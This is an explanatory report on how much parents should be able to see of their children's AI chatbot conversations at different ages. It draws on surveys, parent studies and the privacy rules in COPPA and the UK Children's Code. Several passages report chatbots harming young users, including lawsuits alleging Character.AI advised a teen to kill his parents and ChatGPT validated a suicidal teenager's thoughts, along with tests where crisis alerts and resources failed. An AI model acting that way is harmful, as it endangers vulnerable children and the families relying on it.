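# How much parents should see of their children's AI chatbot conversations, by age

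## What a parent can be shown, and why age matters

Many children use AI chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini for homework, for fun and to talk about their lives. Parents can learn about those conversations from the company's parental controls, from monitoring software on a phone or school laptop, from looking at the device, or from the child. In this report, visibility means whatever a parent can learn in these ways. It can range from every word to nothing, and the amount that suits a child who has just learned to read may not suit one who is nearly an adult.

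### One week of chats, seen six ways

Ida, the first of two invented children, is 7. On Monday she asks a chatbot for help with subtraction. On Wednesday she complains that her best friend won't play with her any more, and on Thursday she asks whether two girls can get married. On Saturday, after being told off, she types that she wants to hurt herself.

Tom is 15. On Monday he asks a chatbot for help with an essay on *Romeo and Juliet*. On Wednesday he has a row with his father and types out his side of it at length. On Thursday he asks how people know they are gay, and whether he has to tell anyone. Late on Saturday he writes that he cut himself last winter and has been thinking about it again.

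| What the parent gets | Ida's parents see | Tom's parents see |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript access: all messages and replies in full | Every word of the week | Every word of the week, including his complaints about his father |
| Summary: a few sentences of paraphrase | Practised subtraction, fell out with a friend, asked about marriage, spoke of hurting herself | Worked on an essay, argued with his father, asked about being gay, mentioned past self-harm |
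| Topic list: subject labels only | School, Friends, Family, Feelings | School, Family, Sexuality, Mental health |
| Usage report: time spent and which bots | 50 minutes, one chatbot | Four hours, two chatbots |
| Safety alert: a message about serious risk | Perhaps a warning on Saturday | Perhaps a warning on Saturday |
| Nothing | Whatever Ida mentions | Whatever Tom mentions |

Products can combine these. A parent whose account is linked to their child's might get a weekly usage report and a safety alert when something looks dangerous.

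Ida loses little if her parents read everything. When a 7-year-old says she wants to hurt herself, her parents need her exact words and the chatbot's answer to judge whether she is cross or in trouble. If Tom's parents read a transcript to learn about Saturday's conversation, they also learn about Thursday's, before he has decided whether to tell them himself. A topic list is hardly better for him, because the label "Sexuality" reveals the one thing he was keeping back, and his parents can't judge from "Mental health" how worried to be. A company could make sexuality a protected topic, which parents see only if there is serious danger, but its system would then have to recognise both the subject and the danger correctly.

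Safety alerts depend on the same judgement. If the system classifies Saturday's message as a remark about last winter and sends nothing, Tom is a missed case, meaning a child in real danger whose conversation triggers no alert. If it flags the suicides in *Romeo and Juliet* on Monday, his parents get a false alarm. Even a correct alert may give them little information. In *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), a product test by the Youth AI Safety Institute, an arm of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, testers posed as teenagers in crisis. One parent account received an email about a prompt that "may be related to suicide or self-harm", with no indication of when the conversation took place. More than a dozen other linked accounts, all with explicit talk of suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, produced no alert. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, says that alerts start only about three hours after linking,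 and some of those accounts had been linked for less time than that.

### Four questions to ask of any tool

The names of the options hide a good deal of variation. Four questions bring it out.

- What does the parent see? It may be words, a paraphrase, labels, minutes or a bare warning. A tool can also show the child's messages and leave out the chatbot's replies, or the reverse.
- When? A log that Tom's parents open on Sunday evening is no help on Saturday night. OpenAI's target for its alerts is one hour. When testers from the Youth AI Safety Institute disclosed similar things to mental health apps for teenagers, a parent or guardian got a phone call within 15 minutes.
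- What triggers it? Some tools let parents look whenever they like, and some send a report on a fixed day. Others wait until a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) or a human reviewer picks out a conversation, so that the parent depends on someone else's idea of what matters.
- Does the child know? A child who knows that a parent can read along may leave things out, including things the parent would most want to hear. One who finds out afterwards may feel spied on.

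The answer to the last question can change what the child types, and therefore what any of the other options can detect. The question is easy to overlook because the answer changes nothing on the parent's screen.

### Why a chatbot log is not like a browsing history

Parents have had web filters, browsing histories and screen-time limits for years. A browsing history is useful evidence because parents can usually open the same pages their child visited. Chatbots have no fixed pages. Driscoll, Vucharatavintara and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* that the exchange is open-ended, the reply is tailored to the child, and one conversation can move from searching for facts to creative writing to emotional support. In one scenario they showed parents, a child asks, "Can I climb on the roof to see the stars better?"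 In a list of topics, that question would probably appear under science, but parents worried about whether the child understood the danger and about a reply that looked helpful but undercut their approach to safety.

Messages to friends are also private and open-ended, but a friend gets tired or alarmed and may tell an adult. A chatbot is available at any hour and alerts nobody unless its maker has built it to. *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a Common Sense Media survey of 1,204 US children aged 9 to 17, found that a quarter of those who had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI said they sometimes feel it understands them better than most people do.

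A company usually stores these conversations too, at least for a time. In the same survey, 71% of children recognised that chatbots might use what they type for training, though only 24% were certain. A company therefore already has Tom's question from Thursday, but whether his parents should see it as well is still open.

The chatbots themselves may also put children at risk. Driscoll and colleagues cite US lawsuits alleging that Character.AI, a role-playing chatbot, caused a death and advised a 17-year-old to kill his parents, and a court filing alleging that ChatGPT validated the harmful thoughts of a teenager who died by suicide. Product tests have also raised concerns. The Youth AI Safety Institute ran more than 4,000 prompts and rated ChatGPT an unacceptable risk for everyone under 18. In its tests, the new teen version offered no crisis resource in over a quarter of the mental-health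 exchanges where psychiatrists had judged one necessary. UNICEF's *When AI becomes a friend* (2026) describes growing recognition that conversational AI brings "distinct and heightened risks for children".

This gives parents a reason to look even if they trust their child, because reading a chatbot's replies lets them check on the company as well as the child. Topic lists and usage reports don't help with this, since neither contains the replies. One could fairly object that parents needn't be the ones to inspect the product, since the Institute's testers found these failures without opening any real child's conversations. But testers use only the prompts they have thought of, and a bad reply to one particular child may appear only in that child's log.

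### How many children use chatbots, and how much parents know

Common Sense Media's March 2026 survey gives the fullest breakdown by age. The first row of the table covers all the children surveyed, and the other rows cover only those who use some form of AI.

| Share who have ever done this | 9–12 | 13–15 | 16–17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used an AI chatbot | 58% | 71% | 77% |
| Asked AI about their health or body | 42% | 60% | 75% |
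| Asked AI for advice on their future or goals | 36% | 54% | 64% |
| Practised conversations or social skills with AI | 35% | 40% | 50% |
| Discussed feelings or personal problems with AI | 29% | 39% | 48% |

Personal use of AI grows faster with age than use in general, so an older child's transcripts are likely to contain more that is private. But personal use starts early. Among 9- to 12-year-olds, 81% use AI, and nearly a quarter of all children that age have discussed feelings or personal problems with it. Among 16- and 17-year-olds, about 44% have.

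Other surveys give much lower numbers for something that sounds similar. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) found that 12% of US teenagers were getting emotional support or advice from chatbots in autumn 2025. In Britain, Ofcom's *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026) found that 11% of 8- to 17-year-olds used AI as someone to talk to or "as a friend". Wording probably explains much of the difference. Tom might not describe typing out his row with his father as getting emotional support. In the Common Sense survey, only 5% of children would take their feelings to a chatbot first, while 56% would go to a trusted adult.

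Few figures exist for children of Ida's age, and they come from parents. In Pew Research Center's *11% of parents say their child uses a smartwatch*, based on a survey from May 2025, 3% of parents of 5- to 7-year-olds said their child used a chatbot, as did 7% of parents of 8- to 10-year-olds and 15% of parents of 11- and 12-year-olds. Learning apps are a more common way for young children to use AI. According to Axios' *Study zeroes in on AI's youngest users* (2025), nearly 40% of parents of 5- to 8-year-olds said their child had used an app or device with AI to learn.

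Children report much higher use than parents do. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports a second survey, on leisure use, which found that 36% of 9-year-olds, 55% of 11-year-olds and 73% of children by age 13 had used one. The children were surveyed more than a year after the parents, so fast growth could explain some of the gap, and parents not knowing could explain the rest. The most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13, so many of these children are using products that officially exclude them. A child who gives a false birth date may also miss any settings the company has for minors. When the Institute's testers registered as adults and then told ChatGPT they were 13, their accounts stayed on the adult version.

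*What parents say about their teen's AI use* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,458 US teenagers aged 13 to 17 and their parents. Among the teenagers, 64% said they used chatbots, but only 51% of parents said their teenager did. Another 18% of parents said no and about three in ten were unsure, so the 13-point gap may be due more to parents who don't know than to parents who are confident but wrong. About four in ten parents had never talked to their teenager about chatbots. Only 18% were comfortable with a teenager seeking emotional support from one, so teenagers who do have a reason not to tell their parents.

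Parents also cannot count on hearing about it when something goes wrong. In the March survey by Common Sense Media, 17% of children who used chatbots had seen something from one that they felt was not OK or not meant for their age. A third of them told a trusted adult the last time it happened, and 53% did not. These figures are rough because the group included only about 140 children, but they suggest that parents miss a lot if they rely only on disclosure, meaning a child telling an adult of their own accord.

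### Two claims and the idea of evolving capacities

Parents have a duty to protect their children and a right to what they need to do it. They can hardly respond to Saturday's message if they never learn of it. But children also have a claim to some privacy, which grows as they get older. A 15-year-old who is working out whether he is gay, for example, has an interest in choosing who knows and when. If he can't choose, he may stop asking anyone.

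The United Nations' *Convention on the Rights of the Child* (1989) contains both claims. Article 18 gives parents the primary responsibility for a child's upbringing. Article 16 protects every child against "arbitrary or unlawful interference" with privacy and correspondence, which leaves room for interference with good reason. Article 5 connects the two by requiring states to respect parents' right and duty to guide the child "in a manner consistent with the evolving capacities of the child". As children become more able to understand and decide for themselves, parents should direct them less and leave more to them. The drafters first put a safeguard for parental authority in the privacy article, then recast it as Article 5. Parents' guiding role therefore limits a child's privacy, and that role is meant to shrink as the child matures.

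The Committee on the Rights of the Child, which oversees the UN convention of the same name, says in *General comment No. 25* (2021) that parents' monitoring of a child's digital activity should be proportionate and in keeping with the child's evolving capacities. It opposes digital surveillance that is routine, indiscriminate or hidden from the child, and favours the least intrusive means that works. It also warns that careless monitoring can keep a child from calling a helpline or searching for sensitive information. But the Committee accepts much of the case for protection, including that children may meet risks earlier than their parents expect. The comment is non-binding guidance, and the United States, home to the largest chatbot companies, has never ratified the Convention.

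Both claims assume a parent who means well. The Committee on the Rights of the Child notes that privacy may be vital where parents are the threat. One character in the tests of ChatGPT was a 14-year-old girl who lives with an abusive father and says he would kill her if the chatbot contacted him. An alert sent to a linked account could reach him.

The Convention sets no age at which guidance should loosen, so the ages come from national laws and companies. Most use age tiers, which apply one level of visibility to a range of ages. Tiers are simple to run, but the Committee observes that children's competence develops "unevenly across areas of skill and activity". Tom may be quite able to read about sexuality on his own on Thursday but judge his own danger poorly on Saturday night. A rule based only on his age has to treat both conversations the same way.

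## What 24 parents said they wanted to see

Driscoll and colleagues showed example conversations to 24 U.S. parents of children aged 6 to 18 and asked what they would want to hear about each one. They used examples because parents who have never watched their child use a chatbot can only guess what they would want to know.

### Twelve made-up conversations

The researchers produced the examples with GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model. They gave it a random profile of a child (age band, gender, ethnicity, family income and some personality traits), and it wrote a message that such a child might type, then replied as a chatbot would. The model then compared the exchange with all the earlier ones and labelled it unique or duplicate, while a second program rejected any exchange too close in meaning to one already kept. The researchers ran this in batches of 20 until a whole batch contained nothing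 new, which left 160 exchanges.

They cut these to 66 by hand, mainly by removing exchanges that raised the same worry about a different subject. Four parents they knew then rated each of the 66 for realism and for concern on seven-point scales. The researchers kept an exchange if its median realism score was above the midpoint and the variance of its concern scores, a measure of how much the four parents disagreed, was above 1. Fifteen exchanges met both conditions, and the researchers dropped three of them for not worrying the parents. The remaining 12 include questions about getting round a school's web filter, opening a door without a key and hacking a social media account, a request for a cruel joke about a classmate, and the message "I love you".

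The disagreement rule limits what we can learn from the study. If all four parents call a message very concerning, the variance is zero and the message is excluded. The rule favours borderline cases, and the final set has nothing about suicide, self-harm, sexual health or sexual identity. Nothing in the set resembles Tom's conversations on Thursday and Saturday.

Each example also has only one message and one reply. In a pilot, longer conversations took parents three to five times as long to check and raised much the same concerns, so the researchers showed more short examples instead. They acknowledge that some harms emerge only after several turns.

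Ten of the 24 parents came from around a university campus and 14 from Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies. Four had a child aged 6 to 8, eight had one aged 9 to 12, six had one aged 13 to 15, and six had one aged 16 to 18. Of the 21 whose child had used a chatbot, 11 had monitored or adjusted that use.

Parents had 45 minutes to work through the examples in random order, and about 15 parents saw each one. They said how concerned they were and why, how they would change the reply, and whether and how they would want to know about the exchange. If an example did not concern a parent at all, the interviewer moved on to the next. The answers therefore show what parents want to see when something concerns them, but not much about the harmless chats that probably make up most of a child's chatbot use.

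### Alerts first, then transcripts

The researchers analysed the interviews in six rounds of four, labelling passages independently and then meeting to settle differences. The last two rounds produced no new themes. The researchers sorted the parents' requests by involvement (when and how a parent takes part) and content access (how much of the conversation the parent sees).

| Request | Involvement | Content access | Parents, out of 24 |
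|---|---|---|---|
| Safety alerts | Hears when something happens | Flagged activity only | 20 |
| Full transcripts | Reviews afterwards | Every word | 13 |
| Summaries | Reviews afterwards | A recap of the conversations or of the child's messages | 8 |
| Constant joint use | Sits with the child | Every word, live | 1 |
| Check-ins during use | Looks in from time to time | Every word | 1 |

The numbers add up to more than 24 because parents could ask for several things. At least nine must have wanted both alerts and transcripts. Driscoll and colleagues report that parents often described transcripts and summaries as additions to alerts rather than as their first choice. Each count is the number of parents who raised an option at least once, so the 16 who never asked for summaries did not necessarily reject them.

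None of the five requests is for a usage report. The closest code in the researchers' codebook is for an alert whenever the child uses the app. Another code covers parents who wanted no report at all, sometimes to protect the child's privacy.

Some parents asked for more monitoring than the example they were discussing seems to warrant. One parent asked for alerts on "trigger words" while discussing a question about leaving the stove on. Another wanted a copy of the transcript after reading the question about opening a door without a key. A third, shown "I love you", was content with a weekly summary of keywords.

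### A question about starting a fire

In one example, a child types, "How can I start a small fire in my room without getting caught?" The chatbot answers, "Sorry, but I can't assist with that," which would pass a test for dangerous advice.

The child's question still worried parents. One thought the child had "some ill intentions" that someone should address right away. Another suspected that children feel comfortable asking a chatbot such things because they expect it not to tell their parents. Across the study, 20 of the 24 parents raised the possibility that a child meant harm, and 13 complained that the chatbot had missed the reason behind a message. If the chatbot only refuses, the conversation ends before anyone learns whether the child is curious, angry or planning something.

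Across the examples, 14 parents wanted the chatbot to ask what the child meant, and 16 wanted it to send the child to a person or a support service. For the fire question, one parent suggested "a parent or trusted older sibling". If the child followed that advice, the parents might hear about the fire without any monitoring. But a child who has asked how to avoid getting caught may well ignore it. Parents also wanted alerts about worrying messages.

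To meet that request, a company would have to base its alerts on what the child types, because a system that looked only for harmful replies would flag nothing here.

Another child in the examples asks for a picture of a naked person and also gets a plain refusal. One parent objected that questions like that can lead to "a lot of potential damage". The case for telling parents depends more on age here than with the fire, because a bedroom fire endangers the household however old the child is. A 15-year-old who asks for a naked picture is probably curious, and an alert would embarrass him without protecting him from much. If a 7-year-old types the same words, her parents may need to find out whether someone has shown her something.

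Parents don't necessarily want the chatbot to refuse the older child either. *Exploring Parent-Child Perceptions on Safety in Generative AI* (Yu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) reports that the parents interviewed would rather a curious 13-year-old who asked for nudity got a gentle, age-appropriate answer.

### Preferences followed the child

Alerts were the most common request in every age group, so the groups differed mainly in what else parents wanted. Parents of younger children were more likely to ask for full transcripts, and a few wanted to take part in the conversation, while parents of older children preferred alerts.

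Some parents planned to step back as their child got older, so that a teenager could ask for help with something sensitive without expecting a parent to read it. Others thought constant access might feel intrusive but put safety first.

This is modest evidence for an age pattern, because only four parents had a child under 9 and the researchers compared different families at one time instead of following the same families over time. They also warn that their frequencies may not hold for parents in general. The pattern does agree with earlier research on other media, in which parents moved from restriction towards negotiation as children matured.

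Factors other than age also mattered. One parent expected to monitor a younger son differently because he had a different personality and would use the chatbot for different things. What the child had typed mattered less. Each parent tended to make the same few requests about what they wanted to see across examples, while different parents requested a wide range of things for the same example. Their wishes about the chatbot's replies, however, changed with the example. Driscoll and colleagues conclude that tailoring replies to each family may achieve more than tailoring visibility.

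Taken at face value, this finding supports a simple product in which parents choose a single level of visibility for each child. That would suit Ida, but for Tom it brings back the problem of treating Thursday and Saturday alike. A protected topic works only if visibility changes with the subject. We can't tell from the study whether parents would accept that, because only one of the 12 examples was about sex, and none involved a child asking for help with something they might reasonably want to keep from a parent.

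### Privacy by default

Driscoll and colleagues found that parents commonly disregarded children's privacy in favour of broad access. They worry that such access would erode children's trust, so they do not recommend simply giving parents what they asked for.

In their proposal, children have privacy by default. A parent who wants to see more must state a purpose, and the access lasts for a limited time. Parent and child agree on who sees what, when, why and for how long, perhaps with the chatbot mediating, and they can revise the agreement. If the chatbot alerts a parent to something worrying, it first suggests a short conversation with the child. If more access is necessary, the child is told, and access returns to the minimum when the concern is resolved.

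This would serve Tom better than giving his parents access to transcripts or telling them nothing. They would get an alert on Saturday night and talk to him. If they were still frightened, they could read his messages about self-harm for, say, two weeks, with his knowledge. But the researchers did not test the proposal with parents or children, and it leaves some hard decisions open.

They do not say who decides when a concern is resolved. Tom's parents know how he is sleeping and eating, but a frightened parent may never feel the danger has passed. Tom might say he is fine because he wants his privacy back. The company sees only what he types, and he may have stopped typing about self-harm because he knows his parents are reading. A doctor or counsellor could judge better than any of them, but many families won't have one involved.

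It would help if the parents' access ended after two weeks unless they gave a new reason, which Tom could see. Nobody would then have to declare him well for the access to end. His parents could still renew it indefinitely, and the company could prevent that only by overruling them about their own child, with less information than they have.

The purpose also has to determine which messages the parents can open, or Saturday's alert will let them read Thursday's questions too. The company could give them only the flagged conversation and later ones on the same subject, but Tom might write about self-harm and being gay in the same message.

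The proposal is harder to apply to Ida, because a 7-year-old can't negotiate an agreement about access and her age is reason enough to read everything. The proposal sets no ages, although the same researchers recommend adapting parental controls to the child's age. One way to combine the two ideas is to let the minimum change with age. It could be full transcripts for Ida and only safety alerts for Tom, with anything more requiring a reason and an end date.

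Even then, Tom's parents would have no reason to ask for access if they received no alert on Saturday, as happened with most of the linked accounts in the Youth AI Safety Institute's test of ChatGPT.

### Where psychologists draw the line

For *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025) chose eight excerpts from 253 logs of real conversations with Character.AI characters. Eleven people aged 13 to 21 had donated the logs of their own chats. Eight parents and 13 people with a background in developmental psychology each read about four excerpts and discussed what should happen next.

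Many of the parents wanted to hear about sex, drugs, bullying and disturbing role-play as well as crises. One wanted to be told about "even the most minor" exchanges, or to be told before a child began talking to a disturbing character. The experts would generally involve parents only in a crisis, such as suicidal thoughts or repeated self-harm. For ordinary sadness or loneliness, they preferred the chatbot to offer a helpline or encourage the child to talk to someone. They doubted that every parent would react well, and one predicted that no young person would willingly use a service that logged every conversation for parents.

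Parents also tended to treat a single mention of suicide or flirtation in the excerpts as high risk, while experts looked for repetition. Tom's message on Saturday would probably worry both groups, but the experts disagreed about when to report such messages. One said that any mention of suicide should be reported, as it would be in counselling. Another would answer a passing mention with a helpline and tell the parents if a pattern developed. A company that followed the second expert would send fewer false alarms but might miss a child who mentions suicide only once.

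The parents and experts in Yu and colleagues' study agreed that an alert should explain what happened and suggest how to talk about it, rather than provide a raw transcript. That seems to conflict with the 13 parents in Driscoll and colleagues' study who wanted every word. Age may explain part of the difference, since the parents in Yu and colleagues' study had at least one child aged 13 to 21. Both groups were small, and anyone with a relevant degree counted as an expert.

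### What teenagers have said

Driscoll and colleagues interviewed no children because they thought it wrong to show them potentially upsetting examples at such an early stage. They list the lack of children's views as a limitation. Evidence from teenagers comes from other studies, which asked somewhat different questions.

For *What Parents Can See*, Berkane, Bischops and colleagues (2026) collected 1,628 Reddit posts about young people's use of AI companions, written between January 2023 and July 2026. Of these, 1,489 came from forums for teenagers and 139 from forums for parents. The researchers developed categories by hand and used a language model to apply them to all the posts.

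| Subject of the post | Teenagers' forums | Parents' forums |
|---|---|---|
| Using a companion for emotional support or advice | 31% | 19% |
| Using a companion for romance or sex | 25% | 36% |
| Sexual or age-inappropriate content as a risk | 6% | 47% |
| Attachment and dependence as a risk | 19% | 16% |
| Emotional support as a benefit | 27% | 5% |

Berkane and colleagues argue that parents notice chatbot use that has obvious signs. They can see that a child is up late for hours, and sexual messages stand out when they read the log. A teenager's complaints about a friend have no such signs, and the messages look ordinary. If this is right, Tom's parents could skim Wednesday's transcript, see a boy grumbling about his father, and miss that the chatbot had become the one he confides in.

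People who post on Reddit are not typical of all families, and 139 parents' posts are a small sample. Parents may also write about sex because it alarms them, even if they have noticed the emotional support too. The posts do show that parents lean towards control. Of these posts, 39% described restricting use, 37% supervising it, and only 3% using the companion with the child. The researchers did not code what teenagers thought of any of this.

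In a larger study, *Balancing Supervision & Independence in the Digital World*, the research company Kantar surveyed teenagers as well as parents in the United States, Brazil and Germany about supervision tools and teenagers' right to privacy. Google, which paid for the study and makes supervision tools, reports that both groups saw value in supervision and wanted more flexible tools that they could use together. The questions covered technology in general, and a teenager who accepts a screen-time limit may still object to a parent reading what he tells a chatbot.

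Yu and colleagues interviewed seven teenagers and 13 parents in early 2024, and the teenagers did talk about AI specifically. Some wanted parents to check what a product can do before allowing it, and to set different rules for different products. One teenager would restrict Character.AI and similar conversational apps but not ChatGPT, because people used it mainly for information. For products that seemed safe, they wanted parents to talk about risks and ethical use instead of adding restrictions. Their reported suggestions do not cover whether parents should read the chats. The distinction between conversational apps and ChatGPT is also less useful now that teenagers take personal problems to general chatbots as well.

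## Where the law draws age lines on parental access: COPPA and the UK Children's Code

In the United States, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) gives parents of a child under 13 a legal right to see much of what the child has typed to a chatbot. Congress passed it in 1998 to control what websites collect from young children. Britain's Children's Code lets companies decide how much parents can see, but expects them to tell the child when a parent is watching. Both depend on the child's age, but in very different ways.

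### What COPPA gives parents

COPPA covers commercial online services aimed at children under 13, and general services whose operators know a user is under 13. With a few exceptions, operators need a parent's consent before they collect personal information from the child. They must also check that the consent comes from a parent, for example through a card payment, a video call or a signed form.

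After parents consent, they can still ask what types of information the company collects, see "any personal information collected from the child", order the company to delete it, and refuse further collection. The current regulation granting these rights is *Right of parent to review personal information provided by a child*, in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations.

The regulation doesn't mention chatbots, so whether a chat log counts as personal information depends on how the regulation defines the term. Under eCFR's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule*, personal information includes names, addresses and recordings of a child's voice. It also includes anything about the child or her parents that the company collects from her online and combines with an identifier, such as an email address. If Ida has an account, the company stores her messages with an identifier.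 Her message about hurting herself is plainly information about her, and her complaint about her friend probably is too. A subtraction problem copied from a worksheet may not be, but it would be easier for a company to show her parents everything she typed than to separate the two kinds of message.

The right of review does not clearly cover the chatbot's replies, because the company generates them rather than collecting them from the child. Ida's parents might get what she wrote in Saturday's conversation but not the answer she received.

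Parents would also have to ask for the log. When the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency that enforces COPPA, wrote the original rule, one commenter wanted companies to keep parents informed continuously. The FTC (1999) declined because this would burden both companies and parents, and parents might not want the information. It also set no deadline for answering requests, saying only that it expected companies to respond promptly. The right of review is therefore no substitute for a safety alert, since parents who don't know that anything happened on Saturday have no reason to request the log.

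When a parent asks what types of information a company collects, the company only has to describe what it collects from children in general, which its privacy notice must already include. The answer might be "messages", with no list of the topics the child discussed.

COPPA doesn't exempt any topic from parental access. During the 1999 consultation, a magazine publishers' association pointed out that a child might not want a parent to see some things, such as a request for advice about problems with that parent. The FTC replied that the Act gave it no authority to exempt any kind of information. If a 12-year-old tells a chatbot that her father hits her, her father can ask to read the message. The company must verify that he is her parent, but nothing requires it to consider whether she is safe with him. The regulation also shields the company from liability for disclosing the message if it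 acts in good faith and follows reasonable procedures.

The rule does let a company collect a child's contact details without parental consent to protect her safety. The FTC gave the example of a chat room operator reporting a child's claim of abuse to the authorities. This helps the child only if someone at the company notices the claim before her father asks for the log.

### When the company doesn't know a child's age

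The most popular chatbots officially exclude children under 13, so COPPA applies to them only when they have "actual knowledge" that a user is younger. FTC staff explain in a guide for businesses that a general service doesn't have to investigate its users' ages. If it asks for a birth date in a neutral way, it can rely on the answer, even a false one, until it learns otherwise. So if a 9-year-old claims to be 19, her parents lose their right under COPPA to review her messages.

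A child may later reveal her age by mentioning her teacher or her birthday party. The staff guide covers a similar case, in which a child reveals her age on a forum. The company may not have actual knowledge of her age if nobody there is aware of the post, but it may if it monitors what users write. Chatbot companies run software over every message, and it is unclear whether a program's guess that a user is 9 counts as actual knowledge.

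Her parents can remove the doubt by telling the company. The company must then either meet COPPA's notice and consent requirements or delete her information. Parents who want to see the log should ask for it when they report the account, because the company may delete the log if it closes the account.

Companies have a commercial reason to exclude young children officially, since many parents never complete the consent process. A chatbot maker that sets its minimum age at 13 avoids this problem. At an FTC workshop in 1999, a Disney representative described a system that asked parents to consent by email and then to confirm. A third of parents agreed, 30% refused and 37% never responded, though these figures are old and come from one company.

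Parents may also have less access when a school provides the chatbot. A school can consent in the parents' place if the company uses the child's information only for education, and the company must then let the school, rather than the parents, review that information. FTC staff merely advise schools to consider letting parents see it too. COPPA doesn't cover most nonprofit services.

### What changed in 2025

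The FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) amended the regulation effective 23 June 2025 and gave companies until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. The amendments changed what companies may do with children's information and how long they may keep it, but left the parent's right of review unchanged.

Companies now need a parent's separate consent to give a child's information to a third party, unless the product can't work without sharing it. A talking toy may have to send a child's words to another company's model to get a reply, and that doesn't require separate consent. The toy maker does need separate consent to share the child's conversations for training an AI model. Parents can refuse, and the toy maker can't require their consent as a condition of using the toy.

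The separate consent applies only to sharing data with third parties. A company that trains its own model on Ida's chats is using them internally, and her parents' ordinary consent may cover that. Her parents can still order the company to stop using her information, but it may then end her access.

The amended rule also bars companies from keeping children's information indefinitely. They must publish a policy that states the purpose of keeping it, the business need and a timeframe for deletion. Some companies and trade groups had asked for exceptions, including one for online games that preserve players' communications. The FTC refused, but a company may still keep information for a set time after a child stops using the service.

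This protects children from companies, but it also leaves parents less to review. FTC staff confirm that companies don't have to keep information just in case a parent asks for it later. If a company deletes chats after 30 days, Ida's parents can't look back to see whether she wrote something similar in the spring.

### The UK's sign that a parent is watching

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, wrote the Children's Code, a set of 15 standards for online services that children in the UK are likely to use. The code covers everyone under 18. According to the law firm Harper James, it sets out how the UK's data protection law applies to children and is not a new law.

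Under Standard 11, in the ICO's *Parental controls*, a service that lets parents monitor a child's activity should show the child "a clear and obvious sign", such as a lit icon, whenever monitoring is active. It should also explain the monitoring in a way the child can understand, and tell parents about the child's right to privacy. The recommendations for each age band are as follows.

| Age | For the child | For parents |
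|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Audio or video explaining that a parent is told what they do online, to help keep them safe | Material on the child's right to privacy and how the child's expectations are likely to grow |
| 6–9 | The same, including location if the parent can see it | The same, plus help with explaining the service and discussing privacy |
| 10–12 | The same, plus material on the service and privacy rights that the child can use alone | The same, but noting that the child's expectations are likely to be growing now |
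| 13–15 | Audio, video or text on how the service works and the balance between parents' and children's privacy rights | Material on the child's right to privacy |
| 16–17 | The same as for 13–15 | The same as for 13–15 |

Every band also includes the sign. The ICO calls the table a starting point and lets companies develop their own versions.

None of the age bands limits what a parent can see. A company could give parents full transcripts whether the child is 5 or 17 and still follow every recommendation in the table, although other parts of the code, such as the duty to put the child's best interests first, might prevent this. The bands change how the company explains the monitoring. The main change comes at 13, when the company goes from just telling the child that a parent is being informed to explaining that both parent and child have rights. The recommendations don't change again at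 16.

The ICO considers age because it believes persistent monitoring may weaken a child's sense of private space and affect how they form an identity, especially as they mature. The standard cites no research for this. The concern fits Tom's questions on Thursday better than Ida's subtraction, but the standard treats the sign as equally necessary for both.

An icon works well for a parent who can read along, because Tom can see it before he types. It is less clear what the icon should do when parents receive only safety alerts. Software checks every message, so the icon could stay lit all the time, but then Tom might think his parents were reading everything. If it lit up only when an alert went out, the signal would come too late to affect what he told the chatbot. Tom would learn more from a short explanation of what triggers an alert and what his parents would see.

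To follow the table, a company also has to know which age range a child falls into. According to the ICO's *FAQs on the 15 standards of the Children's code*, some standards, including the one on parental controls, recommend different designs for different age ranges. If a company can't establish ages with enough certainty for the risks involved, it should apply the code to all its users.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since added a legal duty to consider how best to protect and support children, including their different needs at different ages. The full text of the code, the ICO's *Age appropriate design*, dates from 17 October 2022, before the Act. A guide for businesses in Northern Ireland, *Comply with the Children's code to protect children's privacy online*, covers the new duty and still lists 15 standards, including the requirement to show children a sign when they are being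 monitored. The Act therefore seems to have added to companies' duties without replacing standard 11.

### Who can ask for a British child's data

Under UK data protection law, the right to ask a company for a copy of a child's personal data also belongs to the child, not the parent. Children can use this right themselves once they understand what it involves. Scottish law presumes that a child of 12 or over understands enough, unless there is evidence otherwise. The rest of the UK has no fixed age, so the company has to consider each child individually.

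If Tom's parents asked a chatbot company for his messages, the company should normally deal with Tom, because a 15-year-old is likely to understand the request. His parents could act for him if he agreed, or if it was clearly in his best interests. After Saturday's message, a company might reasonably decide that it was in his best interests, but that would not automatically justify releasing Thursday's message. Ida is 7, so her parents would usually make the request for her.

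The UK right probably covers more of the conversation than COPPA's does. It applies to information relating to a person, whoever produced it, so a chatbot's reply that discusses Tom's self-harm could count as his data. But a company normally has a month to respond, so the right can help a parent find out what happened but won't help in an emergency.

These rules govern formal requests, but a parental control can display Tom's chats without one. His parents might be able to see chats in the product that they could not easily get by writing to the company. This makes the sign more important, because it may be the only way Tom finds out that they can see his chats.

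COPPA doesn't require a sign that tells children when a parent is monitoring them. Its notices go to parents, and a 12-year-old may never learn that her father has requested her messages. The Committee on the Rights of the Child opposes monitoring that is hidden from the child. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on protecting minors, issued under the EU's Digital Services Act, also recommend telling minors when a parent turns on a control and showing a sign while monitoring is active. They treat parental tools as an addition to safe design, so a company can't rely on parents to make up for an unsafe product. However, the guidelines apply to online platforms such as social networks and may not cover a stand-alone chatbot.

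### Ida turns 13 at midnight

Suppose five years have passed and Ida is 12. On the night before her 13th birthday, she tells a chatbot that she has been skipping lunch and hiding it from her parents. She starts at 11:30 and stops an hour later, so she turns 13 during the conversation.

If Ida lives in the United States, her parents have a right under COPPA to review her messages until she turns 13 at midnight. COPPA defines a child as someone under 13, so it does not cover what she types after that. The eCFR text has no clause on what happens to the earlier messages. One reading is that the company collected them from a child, so her parents can see them for as long as it keeps them. Another is that only the parent of a child has the right, and Ida is no longer a child under the Act. The first reading seems better, because the limits on keeping children's information would do little for a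 12-year-old if they disappeared on her next birthday. Even so, her parents would see only the messages from before midnight, and the later ones might include how long she had been doing it.

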